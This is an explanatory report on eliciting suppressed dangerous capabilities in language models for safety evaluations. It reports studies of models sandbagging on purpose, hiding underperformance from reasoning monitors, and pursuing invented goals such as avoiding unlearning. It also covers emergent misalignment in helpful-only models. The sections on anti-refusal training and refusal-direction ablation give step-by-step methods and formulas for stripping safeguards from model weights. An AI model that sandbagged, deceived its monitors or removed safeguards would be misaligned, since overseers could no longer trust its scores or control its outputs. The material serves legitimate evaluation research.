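# Unlocking suppressed capabilities in language models without training data from the target domain

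## What the evaluator wants to know, and why examples may be missing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by growing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and companies base their safeguards on the results. A model that does well on a virology test may get stricter protection or may not be released. These decisions depend on the tests measuring the full extent of what the model can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform a task as well as it can.

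Evaluators often try to bring out a model's abilities by prompting, which means wording the request to get the best answer. Prompting can miss abilities that the model has, and brief training on good examples of the task brings them out more reliably. For dangerous tasks, evaluators often lack these examples. Domain-agnostic methods use no questions, answers or documents from the target domain, which is the field in which the evaluator wants to measure the model's capability. An evaluator can train the model to comply with any request, remove the pattern in its internal computation that produces refusals, or train it further on ordinary text and instructions. Whether any of these methods helps depends on why the model scored low.

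### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next word is. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. Later training shapes the model's behavior, teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

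Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, this material is finished texts or answers, and each training step adjusts the model's weights to make those texts or answers more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need finished answers, because the model produces its own attempts, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more common.

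Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to them. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 17 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 consists of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and the model adds their product to the original table. The two thin tables have about 131,000 numbers to train, under 1% of the number in the original table.

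Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Anyone who holds the weights can read and change the activations while the model runs.

### Four reasons for a low score

The simplest reason a model may score below its ability is that it refuses to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, while OpenAI was preparing to publish the model's weights. It scored 0.0 because it would not answer. After further training that rewarded compliance and also included biology material, it scored above human experts. The refusals were visible in its responses, so nobody would mistake the zero for ignorance, but the other causes are harder to see.

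Unlearning is training after pretraining that is meant to delete particular knowledge but may only hide it. The standard test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a question set that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Their unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3%. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to look for the missing answers. The classifiers did barely better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the method had not merely masked the knowledge.

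Later work makes that conclusion look too hopeful. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. One of them, RMU, also from the WMDP project, lowered the score to 26%. The best of six ways of tampering with weights or activations raised it back to 57%. Some of the tampering involved training on biology papers, so part of the rise could be fresh learning. But Che and colleagues found that sixteen steps of fine-tuning, which is very little time to learn a subject, could undo leading unlearning methods.

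Sandbagging is performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, on purpose or by trained habit. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which the model o3 learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at an earlier stage of its training. Newer models are better at hiding it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model can underperform on evaluations without being detected by the monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers push it to evade them. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same model covertly underperformed in safety research, which is also concerning, although the setting differs from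 a test of dangerous skills.

Finally, the capability may be absent because the model never acquired it or has lost it, and someone would have to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the clearest example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed material on dual-use biology from the training text, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models scored low because they had never been trained on that material.

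Refusal, shallow unlearning and sandbagging all suppress a capability, meaning that the model has it but does not show it when asked in the ordinary way. These causes can also overlap. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model trained out of its explicit refusals may still underperform in a less visible way, by giving poor answers instead of refusing.

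In judging risk, whether a capability is suppressed or absent matters more than which kind of suppression is involved. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that an attacker may bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one takes more, and the amount is easier to predict. Yet a model that has the capability and one that lacks it can get the same score before any further training.

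Adding more of the usual scores does not solve the problem. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separates knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of answers, and explains why each misleads when read alone. A knowledge score can overstate the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to state them. A high refusal rate understates the risk if the few answers the model does give are usable. A harm score covers only the responses the model gave.

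### Having a capability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives useful definitions, which it calls informal. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits that capability under some reasonable prompt. The capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know that prompt.

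A prompt is not "reasonable" if it supplies the capability itself. In their example, the task is to translate single words from French to English. An evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt would show only that the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues ran the equivalent of the dictionary test in biology. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of research papers and posed them with and without the abstract. Their filtered models did well with the abstract. That matters for risk, because an attacker may have a search tool, but it is not evidence that the models had the knowledge.

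Under these definitions, an evaluator can hardly ever show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. The definitions also cover only prompting, so they leave out capabilities that a little fine-tuning would reveal, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Most domain-agnostic methods alter the model, so they need a test that covers training as well.

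*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases the distinction on which behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creates one if it enables the model to produce new behaviours within such a budget. On this view, the distinction depends on what the training material adds, not on whether the training is supervised or by reinforcement.

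Their account of reinforcement learning shows why elicitation has a limit. In the common form of the method, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. For any two possible responses, the ideal outcome of training is:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward advantage ÷ β)

Suppose a model has odds of 1 to 100 of giving a correct answer rather than a refusal, the correct answer earns one more point of reward, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, to roughly 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. If the model instead has no idea of the answer and starts at odds of 1 to 10 trillion, the same training raises them only to about 1 to 450 million. Training would get correct answers from the first model but not the second, though both would have looked equally unhelpful in a short test beforehand.

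### Why the examples may be missing

Hazard is the obvious obstacle. A good set of training examples for a bioweapons evaluation would be a partial manual for making one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. Even so, they identified 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive and took them out of the public set. (The two models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the stand-in works for measurement.)

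Examples may also be missing for legal reasons. Lawyers reviewed the WMDP questions against American export-control rules, which cover arms and some technical information. Outsiders face a further problem because AI companies often keep the details of their own evaluations private. Examples are also expensive to produce. The full WMDP benchmark, with 4,157 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

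Sometimes nobody can write the examples, however much the evaluator is willing to pay. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden skill might exceed that of any human demonstrator. Their experiments suggest that training on human demonstrations would then not recover the full skill. When they fine-tuned models on a weaker model's answers, performance rose above the weaker model's level but did not reach the full hidden ability.

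A large developer can get around some of these difficulties. Wallace and colleagues had internal biology datasets, and they used another OpenAI model to insert errors into published laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. An outside evaluator with a few weeks and no biologists may not have these resources.

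Even when an evaluator has examples, training on them can teach the model the ability that the evaluator set out to measure. Wallace and colleagues attribute gpt-oss's improvement on biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater biological ability. That suited their purpose, which was to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, but it would not suit an evaluator who wants to know what the model could already do. More generally, Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy rises with more data whether fine-tuning draws out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

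Training on even a tiny number of examples can make an evaluation harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform, then fine-tuned them on a single correct demonstration of the test task. All of them returned to full performance. But the same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an evaluator who saw a jump could not conclude that the model had been deliberately underperforming.

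### How far the training data stands from the target

It helps to rank possible training material by its distance from the thing under test. The table takes hazardous biology as the target domain.

| Training data | Example | Domain-agnostic? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | WMDP-Bio questions with their answers | No |
| Domain documents | Research papers on dangerous viruses | No |
| Neighbouring science | General biology papers | No |
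| Harmful requests of other kinds | A request for a phishing email, with a compliant reply | Yes, if none concerns biology |
| Ordinary instructions | A request to summarise a letter, with a good summary | Yes |
| Encyclopedia text | WikiText | Yes |

The debatable row is the one for neighbouring science. An evaluator could argue that a paper on harmless viruses lies outside the target domain because it contains no weapons recipe, but experience with unlearning counts against this. Li and colleagues found that their unlearning method worked better when the text it was meant to preserve was quite unlike the biology they wanted to remove, because similar text risked teaching the removed knowledge again. If papers from neighbouring fields can restore knowledge, a rise in score after training on them is hard to interpret.

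A general collection of harmful requests may well include a few about pathogens, and the evaluator has to remove those and their answers before the rest qualifies as data from outside the target domain. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles often used to train and test language models, is about as far from the target as natural text gets, though Wikipedia has articles on viruses too. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker needs few resources to fine-tune on WikiText, since this requires no access to domain-specific data. An evaluator needs few resources for the same reason.

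A model learns less about the target domain from distant data, so a higher score after training is easier to attribute to elicitation. But training on such data may not raise the score. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging models on other tasks and on compliance with harmful requests, and neither restored the performance that the models had recovered after one demonstration of the test task.

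### Measuring how much comes back

To compare methods across models and tests, one needs a common scale. The recovery fraction is the share of the gap between the suppressed score and the full score that a method closes:

recovery fraction = (score after − score before) ÷ (full score − score before)

Say a model would score 70% at full ability, scores 30% while suppressed, and reaches 60% after treatment. The method has closed 30 points of a 40-point gap, a recovery fraction of 0.75.

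The unlearning results from Che and colleagues give examples of real values, though their strongest methods could draw on biology papers and so were not all domain-agnostic. The fraction is 0.70 for RMU and 1.02 for ELM, which went from 24% to 71%. A value above 1 can be noise, or the treatment may have taught the model something. The fraction is 0.19 for TAR, which went only from 28% to 36%, but the TAR models struggled to write fluently, so the low figure may reflect general damage more than thorough unlearning.

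Guessing can greatly inflate the recovery fraction. Suppose a model refuses every question on a four-option biology test and scores zero, when its full score would be 70%. Training it to pick any letter would raise its score to about 25%, a recovery fraction of 0.36, without using any knowledge of biology. It could do better on WMDP-Bio, where O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which would be a recovery fraction of about two thirds. They built a subset of 868 questions that excludes those other models could answer from the options alone, and an evaluator who relies on recovery fractions would benefit from using something similar.

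The larger difficulty is knowing the full score, meaning the score the model would get if nothing were suppressed. Researchers can measure it in the laboratory because they suppressed the capability themselves. They either have the model from before unlearning or have built a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a certain password. An evaluator testing someone else's model has only the scores from before and after trying to unlock the capability. A rise from 30% to 60% closes three quarters of the gap if the full score is 70%, but only half if it is 90%.

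## Training a model to comply with every request

If a model scores zero because it refuses, the obvious remedy is to train it not to refuse. Anti-refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. If the resulting model complies with every request, however harmful, researchers call it a helpful-only model. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's virology capabilities can use examples about fraud or burglary, so that the fine-tuning data contains no virology.

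### How the training works

The usual method has two stages. Researchers first fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with replies that answer them. The model then writes its own replies, and a judge, normally another language model, rewards those that comply. Both stages also include ordinary tasks, because a model trained only on harmful requests can get worse at everything else. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, applied this method to three models, with mathematics problems as the ordinary tasks.

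Wallace and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0%. When they adjusted the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Such a judge checks whether a reply answers the request, but it usually can't check whether the answer is correct, which would take an expert. Under the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, an answer then gets much more reward than a refusal, but a correct answer gets little or no more than a wrong one. So the training should bring out knowledge the model already has without adding much, but it also rewards confident guessing.

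Training a model to comply with every request doesn't require writing any harmful replies. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, and taught it to chat using two public datasets. Before supervised fine-tuning, they removed the turns that a classifier flagged as refusals, about 42% of the turns in the main set of conversations. They then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, after dropping pairs in which the better answer was a refusal and adding new pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal. The finished model refused 15% of the prompts in four refusal tests, compared with 53% for a model trained on the same data without these changes.

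A cruder method was to fine-tune the ordinary chat model on harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Refusals fell to 22%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 63% to 23%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point, so an evaluator who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss in mathematics.

The gentler method builds a new chat model from the base version, so an evaluator who wants to test a finished model needs access to its base version. The rebuilt model will also lack any skills that the developer added in later training.

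Removing every refusal also removes honest admissions of ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Ko and colleagues' ordinary model left 20% of questions unanswered, while their helpful-only model left 2%. The two models were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted (4.6% and 4.8%), but the helpful-only model attempted more, so its share of all questions answered correctly was roughly a quarter higher (4.6%, up from about 3.7%). On a dangerous-capability test, a rise like that could be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

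### Why compliance carries over to other topics

Training a model to comply with fraud requests can raise its score on a virology test only if the model uses much the same mechanisms to refuse fraud requests and virology questions, which it largely seems to do.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that a model depends on around 0.001% or less of its weights to produce harmful answers. Disabling those weights made harmful answers much rarer, even under jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past refusals. Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated types, such as hate speech, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both.

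These weights did not hold the knowledge itself. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The researchers also tried to isolate factual knowledge in the same way and failed. These results fit the idea that an evaluator can change whether a model answers without changing what it knows.

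The evidence is indirect because Orgad and colleagues removed compliance, whereas anti-refusal training adds it. A more direct experiment would train a model to comply on every topic except biology and then test it on biology. Safety training also seems to produce the sharing, which was clearest in safety-trained models and emerged gradually across successive versions of OLMo 3 7B as that training proceeded. This helps evaluators, because safety-trained models are the ones whose refusals they need to undo.

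Compliance also carries over between languages. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained its models entirely in English, and they still complied with most harmful requests when these were translated into Chinese.

But models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, and those refusals are harder to remove. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models tend to decline, including harmful requests, vague ones and ones that need abilities a model lacks. For each set, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates it from harmless requests. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even so, pushing the activations along any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the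 choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal.

Removing the direction for safety refusals had a narrower effect. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. If anti-refusal training has the same effect, a helpful-only model may still reply that it cannot use a tool or that the task is missing a detail, which would look much like a lack of skill in a cyberattack test.

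Anti-refusal training also does not help on tasks the model does not refuse. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused on their cybersecurity tests, so the training brought no meaningful benefit there. Even in biology, only one of their four in-house tests drew many refusals, because the others consisted of harmless questions about related skills.

### What goes wrong in helpful-only models

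AI companies mostly do not release their helpful-only models. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, released a set of them built from public models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 89% of the harmful requests in a standard set. The Jinx version refused none, but scored about 4 points lower on GPQA and 7 points lower on a mathematics test. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 6 and 12 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost almost nothing. The mathematics test has only 64 problems, so its scores are noisy. Zhao and Dong call the losses minor, and for many purposes they may be, but a 12-point loss could easily hide the capability an evaluator wants to measure.

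*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* covers behaviour as well as test scores. The researchers examined helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, as well as the 32-billion-parameter Jinx and a Qwen3.5 model with its refusal direction removed.

Helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 still refused some harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Sonnet 4.5 refused often and Opus 4.5 sometimes. If an evaluator assumes that a helpful-only model always tries, and marks every non-answer as wrong, the score will be too low, though this flaw is easy to catch.

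Sandbagging, the kind of underperformance Taylor and colleagues warned about, is harder to catch. The researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, the ordinary model often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less, so the training doesn't always increase sandbagging.

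Another risk is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that a model learns from narrow training. OpenAI produced it by rewarding its o3-mini model for wrong information or insecure code, and the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version. Anti-refusal training alone can also cause it. Jinx advised users to do dangerous or criminal things, wrote that it wished for world domination, and sometimes invented instructions telling it to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, usually by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so it could help more.

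*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, meaning that a second model judged 7% of its answers to open-ended questions to be misaligned. Fine-tuning on some harmless datasets then raised the score to as much as three times that level. An evaluator who makes a model helpful-only and then trains it again may therefore make it more misaligned, even if the new training data is harmless.

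A misaligned model might give a bad answer to a fair question, and its score would then reflect its misalignment as well as its ability. I worry more about the safety of the test, because evaluating cyberattack skills involves giving the model real hacking tools.

Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also tended to disown their harmful answers when a user asked about them afterwards. This makes little difference when an evaluator asks one question at a time. In a long task, where the model keeps returning to its earlier work, it might stop halfway, and the evaluator could mistake that for a lack of skill.

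Most of the models also went along with users' delusions. This could hurt them on tasks where the right answer contradicts the text they are given, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. Most kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. This matters least for a capability score, but it suggests that the training broke refusals without making the models better at following instructions in general.

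The companies had not published how they trained these models, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Many of the same flaws appeared, and misalignment generally increased with more training, which is a reason to stop once the models no longer refuse. The compliance examples seem to be responsible, since the same amount of harmless data did not have this effect. The results also depended on which model had written the example replies.

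### Training on a written constitution

The researchers then tried to give the models a more coherent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and added conversations about it to both stages of training. The judge now rewarded agreement with the constitution as well as compliance. In a second version, between the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

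Both versions kept compliance high. They reduced misalignment, regret and the tendency to ignore instructions to refuse, and they also reduced political censorship in the Qwen models. The models still often validated delusions, and they behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

Models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged on the arithmetic test significantly more often than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only models. They wrote in their reasoning that doing the task well would hinder the goal they had been given. Occasionally they sandbagged without an assigned goal, in pursuit of one they had made up, such as getting deployed or avoiding unlearning. These models also had the most consistent helpful-only character and rarely expressed regret. For measuring capabilities, the version without the documents looks like the better choice, because an incoherent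 character is less of a problem for an evaluator than a false score.

### Scoring knowledge, compliance and quality separately

*FUSE* explains that knowledge and refusal need separate scores. Anti-refusal training may also damage the model, so that damage needs to be measured too. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has built software that measures all three. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards.

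The ideal test would use realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but the researchers knew of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measure knowledge and compliance separately. To measure knowledge, they use the multiple-choice WMDP questions and compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the first word of its reply, which yields an answer even if the model would have gone on to refuse. To measure compliance, they give the model 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattack, without reference answers, and an automated judge decides whether it complied. They multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate effective dangerous capability. Another model also grades the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, to show whether removing the safeguards has damaged the model.

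The table shows biology results for Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant replies. The last column is accuracy multiplied by compliance, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model size (parameters) | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Compliance | Trivia quality | Accuracy × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 80% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
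| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 89% → 74% | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 93% → 70% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 97% → 84% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 97% → 92% | 0.03 → 0.68 |

The training changed the models' compliance, but accuracy barely moved at any size. This means that the training taught the models little or no biology, and that the safeguards had not been suppressing their biology knowledge on the multiple-choice test. If only the released versions were tested, the largest model would look about as harmless as the smallest, although it has far more knowledge of biology.

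The gap between the released and the altered models is about twice as wide at 405 billion parameters as at 1 billion. The larger models' greater knowledge explains part of this difference. The rest comes from compliance, which rose more in the larger models after training on the same 51 examples, so the gap partly reflects how well the training worked. The same training made the smallest Qwen2.5 model less compliant, lowering the share of biology requests it complied with from 74% to 51%, and its accuracy fell by 6 points.

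A multiple-choice test alone can miss a drop in answer quality. The 8-billion-parameter model kept all of its WMDP-Bio accuracy but lost 23 points in quality on trivia, so a test that required written answers could have badly underestimated it. The largest model lost only 5 points. The toolkit can also remove the refusal direction, which left trivia quality within two points of the original in the Llama models where it worked.

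The product is a rough estimate. A model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless WMDP ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. FAR.AI warns in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that its small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do, so the product could also be too low. The 51 requests include some about ecological bioweapons, so the training was not strictly domain-agnostic for biology.

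### Checks before trusting a helpful-only model

An evaluator needs the original model for comparison, and should run these checks before relying on any score from the helpful-only version:

1. Count the refusals on the dangerous test itself. A rate near zero on a general set of harmful requests doesn't guarantee the same in virology, especially if the training left virology out. Someone should read a sample of the answers and separate refusals from vague replies, claims of inability and requests for more detail.
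2. Compare the two models on harmless tasks that the original answers freely. The tasks should resemble the dangerous test, so if that test calls for long written answers or many steps, these should too. If the helpful-only model does worse, its score on the dangerous test is probably too low as well, and the evaluator should retrain it with more ordinary tasks in the mix.
3. Record how many questions each model attempts and how accurate it is on those. A higher total with the same accuracy per attempt may only mean that the model has stopped saying "I don't know".
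4. Test for sandbagging by giving both models easy problems, with and without a reason to fail. On any dangerous-domain questions that the original model is willing to answer, its score should not be higher than the helpful-only model's. If it is, the higher score is the better guide to what the model can do.
5. Ask open-ended questions that reveal misalignment before giving the model any tools. A long practice task on a harmless subject, followed by a few questions about its own earlier answers, can show whether it holds to its course.
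6. Repeat each check several times. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers evaluated the same fine-tuned model five times at each stage of its training. In a Mistral model, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made the answers to hate-speech requests more toxic on average, and also more variable, so a single run could have given a misleading picture.

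## Removing the refusal direction

An evaluator who has a model's weights can stop it from refusing without training it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controls refusal. When they removed this direction, the models mostly complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Researchers call the removal "refusal-direction ablation" or "abliteration".

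The method appeals to evaluators because it doesn't require showing the model any answers. If a model's virology score rises after the edit, the model can't have learned the virology from the edit.

### Finding the direction and subtracting it

Each layer of a language model reads from, and adds to, a shared list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. At each layer, the list for one prompt is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through each model and recorded these points just before the model would start its reply. They averaged the points in each set, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and divided the difference by its length to get a direction r of length 1.

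Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Ablation then replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (r·x)r

The term r·x measures how far x extends along r. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), r·x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). This new activation has no component along r, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to r, so a model with 4,096 dimensions keeps 4,095 of them.

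Doing this while the model runs means intercepting its activations at every layer and every word. A single change to the weights has the same effect. The tables of weights that write to the residual stream produce outputs that are mixtures of their columns. If no column has a component along r, no output can have one either. So the edit removes that component from each column in advance:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

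Here rᵀW lists each column's component along r. If a table has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3), the first becomes (0.8, −0.6), as before, and the second becomes (−1.44, 1.08). Both are now perpendicular to r, and so is any mixture of them. *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the edited model then runs at the same speed as the original.

Subtraction sets the component along r to zero, but harmless prompts don't necessarily have a component of zero. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average has a component of 2.8 and the harmful average 7.8. Ablation changes both to 0, a value the model's later layers may never have received. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, found that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation, which they attribute to this mismatch. Their alternative adds back the harmless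 average's component, so that every activation ends up at 2.8 along r. The activation (2, 1) would become (2.48, 1.64) instead of (0.8, −0.6).

### What data the method needs

The method needs two contrasting sets of prompts but no replies. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used 32 more of each to choose one. Anti-refusal training also needs either compliant replies or a judge to reward them.

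The harmful prompts can come from outside the target domain. Averaging over prompts on many subjects should largely cancel out what each request is about and keep what the requests have in common. An evaluator with a virology test can therefore compute the direction from prompts that leave out biology.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) fairly directly tests whether a refusal direction found with general prompts carries over to military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions for the study that a soldier might ask and a model might treat as unsafe. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered 3.0% of them. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, using the general prompts that came with their software instead of military ones, the model answered 69.5%.

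That is a large effect for an edit made without any military questions. But the model still refused 29.0% of the time, so a capability test would count more than a quarter of the questions as failures regardless of what the model knew. If the model were right on 80% of the questions it answered, its overall score would be about 57%.

Choosing harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, so that the two sets differ only in harmfulness, doesn't seem to work. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that Petrov (2026) tried this and got no working refusal direction.

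### How well it works on current models

The models that Arditi and colleagues edited are now old, and the developer of one ablation tool has reported that the method increasingly fails on newer ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of open models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same family. An automatic judge evaluated the edited models' replies to 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the editing.

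The table shows the percentage of those prompts that each of the eight larger models refused. Plain ablation removes one direction, and an automated search decides where and how strongly to remove it. The next column gives the best result from any direction-based edit, including versions that preserve the overall size of the weights or remove several directions. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't use a direction, searches for a small change to each weight matrix that makes the outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones.

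| Model | Unedited | Plain ablation | Best direction-based edit | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
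| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Whether newer models were harder to edit varied by model family and method. Direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, but the Mistral pair showed no such difference. ARA did much worse on the newer Qwen model and much better on the newer Gemma. It removed nearly all the refusals from Gemma-4-31B, but an evaluator who tried only plain ablation would conclude that such edits are useless on that model.

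The results also depend on the random starting point of the search. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different starting point, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9 percentage points and a maximum of 25. The larger models had only one run each, so small differences in the table mean little.

The remaining refusals can also be reduced. Other people had already published edited versions of some of these models, and one version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. If an edited model still refuses often, it is worth trying another method, or running the same one again, before deciding that the refusals can't be removed.

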